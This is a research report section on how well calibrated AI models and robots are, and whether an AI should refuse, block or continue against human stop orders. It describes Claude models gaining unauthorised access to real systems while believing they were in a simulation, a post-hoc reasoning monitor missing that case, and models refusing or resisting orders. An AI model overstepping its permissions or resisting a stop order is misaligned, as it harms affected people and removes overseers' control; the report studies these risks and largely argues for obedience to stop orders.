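Some 2026 models are much better calibrated on ordinary questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four options per question, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.059, measured with a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smooth curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly, 82.7%, but had nearly twice the calibration error, 0.115.

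The same models do far worse on questions near the limit of their ability. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, and the models state their confidence in each answer. Its calibration error is the root mean square gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which gives more weight to large gaps. In Scale AI's February 2026 figures, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the error was 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 49 for GPT-5 Pro and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model tested when the exam was first published had an error above 80 points. Calibration has therefore improved, though part of the gain comes from answering more questions correctly.

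Two features of the exam inflate these errors. Its designers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that about 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and a model that answers such a question correctly and confidently loses marks for it. But a pharmacy AI's disputes with physicians are also an unusually hard selection of cases, so good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good calibration in those disputes.

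In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found 9 (10.3%), and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513.

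The model was better at ranking problems by how likely it was to solve them than at estimating those probabilities. When a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

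The way the model chose the problems may explain part of this overconfidence. Even if its errors balance out across all problems, those with high estimates will include a disproportionate share of the overestimates. An AI that refuses only when its confidence is high selects its refusals in the same way, so they may be less reliable than its overall calibration suggests.

### What the measured confidence would justify

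*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked question-answering agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In the "clean" condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of at least 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were spread over more of the scale.

Suppose an AI's refusals were right as often as these answers. Refusing is worthwhile if the odds of being right exceed the loss ratio, so an AI that is right 82.9% of the time can justify refusing up to a ratio of 0.829/0.171, or about 4.8. The table applies this calculation, made here, to the results above:

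| Model and test | Average stated confidence | Right | Highest loss ratio it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, agent questions | 98.5% | 82.9% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, RefusalBench | 95% | 68.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1, RefusalBench | 95% | 40.6% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures it rated 80–89% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 0.6 |

In the pharmacy example, the loss ratio is 0.1 for declining, 1 for blocking and 99 for continuing against a stop order. All four models could justify declining and the first two could justify blocking, but none comes near the ratio for continuing. GPT-5.6 Sol overstated its confidence by about 16 points, which is well within the 50-point margin for blocking but far exceeds the 1-point margin for continuing.

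The comparison is rough because none of these tests involved refusing an order, the last row covers only eight problems, and all the results predate the strongest models of late 2026. The results also describe accuracy over all the cases in a test, whereas an AI that refuses orders needs to be right in the cases where it disagrees with a human.

An AI can be accurate enough to decline orders but still be unreliable at asking about them, because asking depends on noticing small risks. Suppose an AI is 99.5% sure that an order is sound, but such judgements are right only 83% of the time. It won't ask, because it perceives a risk below 1% when the actual risk is 17%.

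### Certified deferral

An operator can also test a model and let it act alone only above a confidence level at which it has proved reliable. Shen certified such levels for small models, but few attempts passed even at an error limit of 20%. The certificate covers the share of wrong answers among those the model gives on its own. It holds only if future questions come from the same source as the test questions and are independent of each other. It doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right, or that the human who receives the other questions will do better.

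A Clopper–Pearson bound gives the highest error rate still plausible given the number of errors in a test. If a model answers all 200 test questions and the test must show that it errs less than 10% of the time, it can make at most 12 errors, as calculated for this report. If the operator tries ten confidence levels and picks the best one, the limit drops to 9, because ten attempts give more chances to pass by luck. A model with a true error rate of 8% would make about 16 errors, so it would usually fail.

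The strongest certified model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 99.8% of the science questions on its own and got 8.1% of them wrong. If its refusals were equally reliable, they would be worthwhile up to a loss ratio of about 11. On questions about common misconceptions, the model could answer only 43.6% on its own and had to hand over the rest.

Shen also found that every model, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, had a median stated confidence between 80% and 100%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. If even larger models behave the same way, those that look well calibrated on easy questions will be poorly calibrated on hard ones, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

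*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) extends certification from single answers to whole tasks. Its agent runs a small model on a local device and passes a step to a larger model when the small model is too uncertain about the next action. The procedure tests different settings on sample tasks. It then guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the agent's average score stays above a chosen minimum and that the agent does not hand over too many steps. The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the samples.

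The guarantee is only as strict as the minimum score, which was 0.69 in one experiment on programming problems, so the agent could satisfy it while failing 31% of the problems. The two methods also have opposite defaults. The model hands over every question if no confidence level passes Shen's test, whereas the agent does everything itself if no setting passes Farzaneh and Simeone's test. Doing everything itself keeps the agent within the limit on calls to the larger model, but it would be a dangerous default for an AI that can block orders.

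Farzaneh and Simeone also found that a model may settle on a poor action early and grow more confident in it as it continues to reason, until its uncertainty is too low to trigger a handover. Their agent therefore stops reasoning once its intended action has stabilised. Reasoning helped GPT-5-mini when it had a reliable accuracy figure, but further reasoning by a model about its own choice doesn't necessarily add any evidence.

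Even a good uncertainty signal separates right steps from wrong ones only moderately well. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, which was also used in the intervention tests described earlier. They computed uncertainty measures from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its chosen action. On 2,411 steps that another model had labelled right or wrong, the best of these measures had an AUROC of 0.71. The same measure had an AUROC of 0.60 when applied to the model's reasoning.

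Handing about 15% of steps to a larger model was still enough to match the success rate of using the larger model throughout. This shows that an agent can save money by asking selectively. But a larger model is always available and never orders the agent to stop, whereas a human supervisor may be busy and may know things that neither model does.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent can be calibrated about each step of a task and still be badly wrong about the whole task, because its confidence in each step doesn't reflect how the steps depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

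Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions by searching documents. Its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Pooling all the steps gave a calibration error of only 12.5 points, because most steps came early and the forecasts were wrong in opposite directions at different stages.

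In August 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered 71.7% of questions correctly, compared with 65.7% before, but its pooled calibration error was twice as large, at 24.8 points. It was overconfident from the start and became more so in longer runs, although only 13 of its forecasts came from the later steps.

Forecasts also drifted towards overconfidence in ALFWorld, where agents had up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 points over the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B overestimated by 30 points early and 83 points late. Successful runs tended to finish early, so a run that was still going after 40 steps was probably failing, but the agents did not lower their forecasts enough. The number of steps taken so far predicted success better than either agent's forecasts. Llama's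 forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293, so the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail.

Both ALFWorld agents are small models, and forecasting success is different from judging whether to obey. Still, people often order an agent to stop after they have watched it for a while and seen something go wrong. If stronger agents follow the same pattern, they will overestimate their chance of success most when they have to decide whether to obey.

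The agents also gave little warning of their first mistakes. Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run on average, and stated 86% confidence in the mistaken action. In 60% of the runs with an error, it later got as close to the goal again as it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in only 10% of them because it had used up too many steps. An agent that asks only when it is unsure would have asked too late in many of these runs.

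### When models explain away the evidence

A model can also misjudge the situation it is in. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

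Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that they had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious incident, the model kept stating that everything was simulated. Other copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task.

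Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company therefore identified both biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task as faults.

A model can wrongly go ahead with an action because it weighs harms badly or because it misjudges probabilities, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 point in a simulation, but the same action does 100 points of harm in a real system. A model that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should expect 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 points from going ahead, so doing so would be reckless even if 95% is the right probability. If biased reasoning raises its confidence to 99.5%, the expected value becomes 0.995 − 0.5 = +0.495, and going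 ahead looks justified. Better weighing of harms would not prevent this second mistake, because the error is in the probability.

A different model correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

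The company also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led it to the same conclusion, that nothing was real.

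## How well calibrated are robots that may stop or refuse?

A language model can state its confidence in words, but the models that control many robot arms usually can't. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", directly into motor commands. Researchers instead estimate a VLA's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible movements.

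OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven numbers, six for the motion of the arm and one for the gripper. For each number, it assigns a probability to every value on a fixed list and picks the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen values into one confidence score. If the gripper setting has a probability of 0.95 and each of the six motions has 0.75, the score is (0.95 + 6 × 0.75)/7, or about 78%.

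This score measures how sure the model is of its next movement, not whether the task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel use it as a stand-in for the chance of success because a robot in a familiar situation tends both to be sure of its next movement and to succeed. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out that this link can fail even for a robot that does everything right. For example, while an arm moves with nothing in its grip, the gripper can be open or closed without affecting the task. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed it at random, the model will be very unsure of the gripper setting, but the task will be no less likely to succeed.

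### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks: three vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and the fourth has longer tasks. Two compressed versions of OpenVLA, tested on three of the groups, brought the total to 22 combinations of model and task group. Each combination had 500 simulated trials, and the researchers recorded the model's confidence before it moved. These are some of the results:

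| Model | Task group | Success rate | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Objects | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| MolmoAct | Long tasks | 77.2% | 0.175 |
| OpenVLA | Objects | 88.0% | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA | Goals | 75.8% | 0.151 |
| OpenVLA | Long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 |
| UniVLA | Layouts | 97.2% | 0.162 |
| NORA | Goals | 88.0% | 0.065 |
| NORA | Objects | 96.0% | 0.210 |

The table includes the lowest and highest errors of all 22. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the tasks they were better at. UniVLA and NORA did not clearly show this pattern, possibly because they compress movements into codes whose probabilities are less closely related to success.

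NORA's calibration error of 0.210 on the object tasks must be mostly underconfidence. It failed in only 4% of those trials, so it can't have overstated its chances of success by more than 4 percentage points on average. A robot this underconfident would stop or ask for help far too often.

The measured error also depends on how researchers combine the probabilities. Taking the highest one instead of the average lowers UniVLA's mean error from 0.123 to 0.049 but raises OpenVLA's from 0.170 to 0.251. These new errors are close to the models' failure rates of 4% and 25%, which suggests that the highest probability is nearly always close to 100%, in which case UniVLA looks well calibrated only because it rarely fails.

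### Confidence during the task

Zollo and Zemel also measured calibration at 100 points in each trial, for OpenVLA and one of its compressed versions on three task groups. In all six cases, the error fell sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or climbed back towards its original level. The gap in confidence between trials that would succeed and trials that would fail was also usually widest around the middle. UniVLA's calibration followed a similar course. (A robot at work doesn't know exactly when it is halfway, so it would have to estimate its progress.)

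The improvement probably comes from what the robot sees as it works. The later decline has to do with the score measuring confidence in the robot's movements rather than the chance that the task will succeed. If a robot knocks a bottle off the table and breaks it, a forecast of success should fall to near zero. But the model may still assign high confidence to movements such as lowering the arm or opening the gripper, so its score stays high. A person is also likely to order a stop at this point, as with the language agents described earlier.

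Averaging the confidence scores from all steps so far separated failures from successes better, but the scores were still too high. At the end of the task, even the trials with the lowest average confidence had high scores, though almost none of them had succeeded.

### The best time to stop

A robot's confidence may be most reliable only after the safest time to stop has passed. Before the robot touches anything, it can usually stop without doing harm, but its confidence is less reliable then. By the middle of the task, it may be holding a glass, which makes stopping riskier.

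An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A robot earns 10 points for carrying a wine glass to the table and loses 100 for dropping it, and it drops 5% of glasses. If it stops before touching the glass, it gives up 10 points when it would have succeeded and saves 100 when it would have failed. The loss ratio is 0.1, so it should stop if the risk is above 9%. At first it can't tell good attempts from bad ones, so it puts the risk at 5% every time and goes ahead, earning 4.5 points on average.

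Halfway through, the robot can identify a tenth of its attempts as having a 40% risk. If it stops then, someone has to take the glass out of the gripper, which loses 30 points. A rightful stop therefore saves 70 points and a wrongful one loses 40, so the threshold for stopping rises to 36%. Stopping is still worthwhile, but it raises the average only from 4.5 points to 4.9. If the robot had received the same warning before touching the glass, the average would have been 7.9.

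A robot can avoid some of this loss by gathering information before it commits, for example by hovering above the glass. Zollo and Zemel tried a rule of this kind on a few simulated attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would halt only if its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and it was touching an object or within a few inches of one. In one attempt, the rule would have stopped the robot before it touched a bottle it later knocked over. In another, confidence started low but recovered before the robot reached the bottle, and the attempt succeeded. The rule also made mistakes, such as flagging a grasp in an attempt that succeeded. Zollo and Zemel present the rule as a proof of concept.

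### Two ways to correct the score

Zollo and Zemel found that a VLA's confidence depends partly on how a person words the instruction. They had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the VLA's confidence across them, while the robot still acted on the original wording. Averaging cut OpenVLA's calibration error by about 40% on the layout tasks (from 0.088 to 0.053) and the object tasks (from 0.060 to 0.036), and by 24% on the goal tasks. The error changed much less for the other three models, which were tested only on the layout tasks, and it rose slightly for MolmoAct.

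The rewordings also changed what the robot would have done. All six motion settings of OpenVLA's first movement matched those produced by the original wording in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the task group, although most of the differences were small.

The other correction adjusts each of the seven numbers separately, because their calibration errors differed by up to a factor of two and the worst-calibrated number changed from test to test. The researchers used a fifth of the trials to fit a separate Platt scaling curve to each number, then averaged the corrected numbers. This consistently gave lower errors than fitting one curve to the overall score, in some cases by almost 20%.

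Both methods leave the robot's movements unchanged, so they are easy to add. But a better-calibrated score may still not show which attempts will fail. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how informative the forecasts are, and with the reworded instructions, OpenVLA's score on the layout tasks improved only from 0.150 to 0.145.

### Can the score pick out failures?

On LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA's raw confidence was slightly worse than chance at telling failures from successes, with an AUROC of 0.45 (Godwin, 2026, *CalVLA*). Godwin then trained the model to be more confident at moments from successful attempts than at similar moments from failed ones. This raised the AUROC to 0.74, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A simple separate predictor that used OpenVLA's internal signals reached 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The test was too small to show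 which method ranks failures better.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish a robot's successes from its failures. The robot in the study succeeded on about nine in ten simulated tasks. A forecaster that always stated the average success rate had a calibration error of only 0.017, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. The paper's own method had a larger calibration error, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876.

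Their method estimates how familiar a situation is. It gives every moment in a set of successful demonstrations a random string of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the strings. The strings for a common situation average out to nearly zero, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar one. A final step uses past successes and failures to turn the outputs into probabilities. The method also works for newer VLAs that produce smooth movements and don't give a probability for each setting.

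On one group of simulated tasks, the researchers briefly handed control to an expert program in the 10% of trials that looked riskiest, which raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Handing over about the same number of trials at random raised it only to 89.7%. But the researchers chose the riskiest trials after the run was over, and a robot that has to decide as it goes might gain less.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a technique from reinforcement learning. They train the forecast of success at each step to match the forecast one step later, and only the last forecast to match the outcome. These forecasts had better Brier scores than ones trained directly on outcomes, both in simulation and on data from a physical arm. They were competitive even when the predictor saw only the action probabilities, so the sequence of probabilities contains useful information about success that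 a simple average can lose.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

A robot doesn't need a calibrated score to ask for help at a reasonable rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early method in which a language model plans in words and a separate controller moves the robot. If someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the language model lists up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability.

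KnowNo then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable probabilities into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the chosen rate is 85%. The researchers collect 400 scenarios with known answers and note the probability that the planner gave to the right answer in each. They then find the cutoff that about 85% of these probabilities reach, say 0.2. In a new scenario, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are in the set, and the robot asks which one the person means. If only one option reaches the cutoff, the robot goes ahead. (The published version uses a slightly stricter cutoff to allow for chance in the choice of the 400 scenarios.)

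The method guarantees that the robot will complete at least 85% of tasks, counting those in which a person helps. The guarantee holds even if the planner is badly calibrated, because a worse planner leads to larger sets and more questions. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%, but it still met the target.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400, the text describes the scene correctly, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the plan. The last assumption failed in a test with a physical robot in an office kitchen. The robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, above the target of 85%, but completed the task in only 76%.

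The guarantee also only loosely limits how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen test, it asked for help in 67% of trials and decided for itself in the other 33%. A target of 85% allows 15 failures in every 100 trials, and all of them could be among those 33. The robot could then satisfy the guarantee while being wrong in 45% of the trials where it decided for itself. An AI with authority to refuse would need a guarantee specifically for the cases where it relies on its own judgement.

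### From plans to movements

KnowNo chooses between a few options in words, while a VLA produces a long series of small movements in which errors can build up. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) therefore trained a small network to track how a VLA's uncertainty changes within each series, using steps that an expert had labelled as needing help or not. In one comparison, the network called for help on 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones, while a conformal cutoff on a single uncertainty score did so on 12% and 3%. The network was much better at noticing trouble, but someone had to label every step, and the researchers acknowledge that those labels are subjective.

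*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to robots that may be unable to do what the person wants. The system generates ten possible series of movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model compares these descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction builds a set of options that can include "none of the above". If the set contains only one series of movements, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and later learns from the demonstration.

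The vision-language model was overconfident at first. When told to put a block in the hole on the side of the person's "dominant hand", it favoured the right-hand hole if all ten predictions ended there. The researchers reduced this error by having the model first list what the person might mean, including that the person is left-handed, and then judge the options under each meaning.

On a physical arm, the system met its target of including the right options 85% of the time, but each task had only 40 test cases. A result of 34 out of 40 would meet the target and still be consistent with a true rate from about 70% to 94%.

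In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent system, R2-VLA, which is trained to predict how far each of its movements will be from what an expert would do. It asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a cutoff. To set the cutoff, they try many values on simulated tasks, keep those that pass a statistical test of how often whole tasks fail, and choose the one that leads to the fewest requests for help. R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group.

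Those targets were low, between 35% and 80%, and the robot asked for help often. With one of the three models, it asked at 49% of its decisions, and its average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the questions. Storing the expert's corrections and consulting them later changes the robot's behaviour, so the researchers have to run fresh tests and choose a new cutoff after each update.

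### Robots that refuse commands

All of these robots ask for help or hand over control, which is the lowest level of authority. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents a simulation, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, in which a robot can also refuse. At each step, a simulated person gives a safe or risky command. The robot receives a noisy estimate of the risk, along with information about the person's trust and mood. It can obey, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification, or propose an alternative.

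The researchers trained a basic agent with a standard reinforcement learning method, then tested it with unfamiliar simulated people and changes such as noisier risk estimates:

| | Familiar conditions | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risky commands that the robot obeyed and that caused harm | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Refusals per episode | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

In the stress tests, the robot refused about twice as often and did harm nearly six times as often. If it had only become more cautious, harm would have gone down, so the increase in both suggests that it had become worse at telling risky commands from safe ones. The stress tests also changed how often an obeyed risky command led to harm, which may explain part of the increase in harm.

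Kuzmenko and Shvai write that masking, which bars the robot from obeying when the risk is high, "eliminates" unsafe compliance, but they report rates of 1.3% in familiar conditions and 8.3% in the stress tests for the agent with masking. Without the milder options of asking for clarification and offering alternatives, the basic agent's rate of harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

The benchmark's main calibration figure is a Spearman rank correlation between the estimated risk and how often the robot refuses. It measures only how consistently refusals become more common as risk rises. A robot that refuses 1% of the least risky commands and 10% of the riskiest can have a perfect correlation of 1, and so can a robot that refuses 10% and 100%. In one comparison, a rule that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold had a correlation of 0.94, and a trained agent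 had 0.93. But the rule allowed harm on 25.8% of risky commands, compared with 0.5% for the agent.

The description of the refusal threshold is also inconsistent. According to the paper, low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold and makes refusal more likely. But under the simple rules, the robot refuses when the risk is above the threshold, so a higher threshold makes refusal less likely. Suppose falling trust raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.74. A robot that used to refuse a command with a risk of 0.65 would now obey it, so it would take more risks for people who trust it less. The threshold also helps determine which refusals count as justified, so the inconsistency may affect the paper's accuracy scores.

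Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate their trust in a robot based on how it responded to ten dangerous requests, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. Because every request was clearly risky, every refusal was justified, so the ratings don't show how much trust a robot loses by refusing a reasonable order. An operator would need to know that to set a refusal threshold.

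### Evidence from physical robots

Very little of this evidence comes from physical robots. Zollo and Zemel's 11,000 trials were all simulated, as were the tests of CalVLA, R2-VLA and the disobedience benchmark. Zollo and Zemel explain that a comparable physical study would take thousands of runs and be far more expensive. Karli and colleagues recorded 629 attempts by a physical arm at four kitchen tasks. Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials of KnowNo on a physical arm that sorted toy food. The arm asked for help in 92% of trials and completed the task in 74%. The robot could not refuse a person's order in any of these physical tests.

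Huang and colleagues give calibration figures for 151 attempts by a physical arm. The last column, calculated here, shows the Brier score of a forecaster who ignores the robot and always states the success rate for that task:

| Task | Successes | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
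| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast does slightly better on all three tasks. It has an unfair advantage because it uses success rates that nobody knew beforehand, but the robot's confidence added no measurable information about which attempts would fail.

The sample of attempts is also too small to measure calibration well. Dividing the 48 towel attempts among ten bins would leave about five in each. Even if every forecast were a correct 50%, the success rate in a bin of five would differ from 50% by about 19 percentage points on average, which is more than the 16-point error the researchers measured.

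## Should an AI obey a stop order however confident it is?

In the pharmacy example, an AI that continues despite a stop order must be right 99% of the time, and none of the tested language models or robots comes near that. Better models might reach it, but some researchers argue that an AI, however accurate it is, should always stop when someone entitled to stop it says so.

On this view, the loss ratio K in the threshold model has no upper limit. As K grows, the refusal threshold approaches 100% and an AI's margin for overstating its confidence shrinks towards zero. An AI with any chance of being wrong can then never justify resisting, however well calibrated it is.

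The view that an AI should always obey a stop order makes more sense as a rule that designers choose for all the AIs they build, including those that turn out to be faulty, than as a claim that a wrongful refusal does infinite harm. Nobody needs to believe that claim, and an AI that did could hardly do anything, because every action carries some risk that it will mishear an order to stop.

### Why confidence might not count

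A rule that lets an AI resist when it is sure enough relies on the AI to judge whether it is sure enough. Carey's robot with the sign error was certain of a claim that was true only half the time, so such a rule would have allowed it to resist.

Even a small share of faulty AIs can make this permission harmful. Suppose that sound AIs are right in 99.9% of the cases where they resist, faulty ones are right in 50%, and K is 99. Resistance must then be right in at least 99% of all these cases, and it falls short if faulty AIs account for more than 1.8% of them. If a faulty AI resists ten times as often as a sound one, the limit is about 1 faulty AI in 550. (The inputs are invented, and the calculation is this report's own.) For a single AI, developers could therefore accept at most a 1 in 550 probability of a fault. Nobody can yet inspect an AI's values closely enough to show that the probability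 is that low.

Clark describes an incentive to weaken the human veto. It applies even to an agent whose goal is human welfare, if the agent is also sure of its ability to pursue that goal, so good values alone would not solve the problem. An agent that doubts its competence has a reason to keep people able to correct it.

A good AI also loses little by obeying stop orders, since, as calculated earlier, even a perfectly calibrated AI gains very little from authority to continue against them. People can usually restart an AI that stops when it should have carried on, but they may be unable to correct the mistake if it carries on when it should have stopped. The blindly obedient robots studied by Milli and colleagues gave up all the extra reward that autonomy could earn, but they obeyed every order, whereas an AI that must obey only stop orders can still choose how to do its work and decline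 tasks it thinks are wrong.

The case for having an AI obey a stop order however confident it is gets stronger when many copies share the same errors, because they could all wrongly refuse in the same situation. A pharmacist who wrongly stops an AI affects only one hospital, and a colleague can reverse the decision.

### Putting obedience above the task

A designer could try to enforce the rule by subtracting a penalty M from the AI's utility whenever it resists a stop order. With a final confidence of q, a benefit G and a harm L, resisting is then worth q × G − (1 − q) × L − M. The threshold rises from L/(G + L) to (L + M)/(G + L). In the pharmacy, G is 100 and L is 9,900, so a penalty of 100 is enough to raise the threshold from 99% to 100%. The penalty has to match only the largest benefit that the AI could expect from resisting. But if the AI thinks it is preventing 1,000 points of harm,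 the threshold falls back to about 92%. (This derivation was also done here.)

Benavoli and colleagues show that a fixed bonus for obeying fails in a similar way when tasks add up. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each unfinished task is worth 4. An AI with two unfinished tasks obeys, because 10 is more than 8, but with three it resists, because they are worth 12. An infinite bonus would not work either. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the AI could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

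One proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which gives each option one score for obedience and another for the task. The AI compares obedience scores first and uses task scores only to break ties. Once a human says "stop", every option in which the AI stops ranks above every option in which it doesn't, however many tasks are at stake. Among the options in which it stops, the AI still picks the one that is best for the task.

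Benavoli and colleagues prove that such an AI never blocks a shutdown the human ordered and never causes one she didn't order. The proof assumes that her preference about shutdown is independent of the task, as with an emergency stop. It also requires the obedience number to depend on her order, so that stopping scores higher when she says "stop" and running scores higher when she says "keep running". An AI that always preferred stopping, or always preferred running, would try to do so whatever she said.

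This model doesn't allow for a mistaken stop order. The human can err about the task, but Benavoli and colleagues assume the shutdown instruction is simple enough for her to get right. Their result therefore shows how to build an AI that always stops, but not that always stopping is best.

They also argue that AI systems should let people leave some options unranked. A physician may see no clear winner between a drug that relieves pain faster and one that causes less drowsiness. If a form forces her to choose, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. An AI that assumes she ranks everything will count the switch as an error, and an AI with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to someone who errs. If she can answer that neither drug is better, the AI no longer has this false evidence of error. As long as she is rational, it then never has a clearly better option than deferring.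 But deferring may not be clearly better than the alternatives either, so incomplete preferences alone don't guarantee that the AI will stop.

### How far Nayebi's guarantee reaches

Nayebi also puts obedience first, but does so with large finite weights. The agent scores its options on five criteria, in descending order of weight: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding side effects and the task itself. Finite weights are enough to keep obedience first because Nayebi caps how much the task can count.

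Suppose the weights for deference, truthfulness and side effects are 7, 4 and 3, and the task can add or subtract at most 1. These numbers are invented but satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits for approval gets +7 for deference and at worst loses 4 for lying, 3 for side effects and 1 on the task, for a total of −1. An agent that acts without approval gets −7 for deference and at best gains 4 for truthfulness and 1 on the task, for a total of −2. The agent always waits because the worst result of waiting is better than the best result of acting. This comparison doesn't depend on the agent's confidence in the task, so overconfidence cannot change the outcome.

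Nayebi's agent obeys stop orders and also waits for approval before every action. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting lowers the payoff if the agent stays silent, but Nayebi's agent can avoid this loss by truthfully telling the user which code it has written.

The agent must still learn what counts as deference, and may learn it imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation has an upper limit proportional to the errors in the agent's planning and in its learned scores. Giving deference more weight helps only up to a point, because the weight also magnifies any error in the deference score. By this report's calculation, if that score can be off by 0.01 on its scale from −1 to +1, no weight brings the guaranteed limit on the probability of unapproved action below 2%.

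Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems assume a limit on the largest error in any situation. Stop orders are rare, so an AI could have a small average error and still misread most of them.

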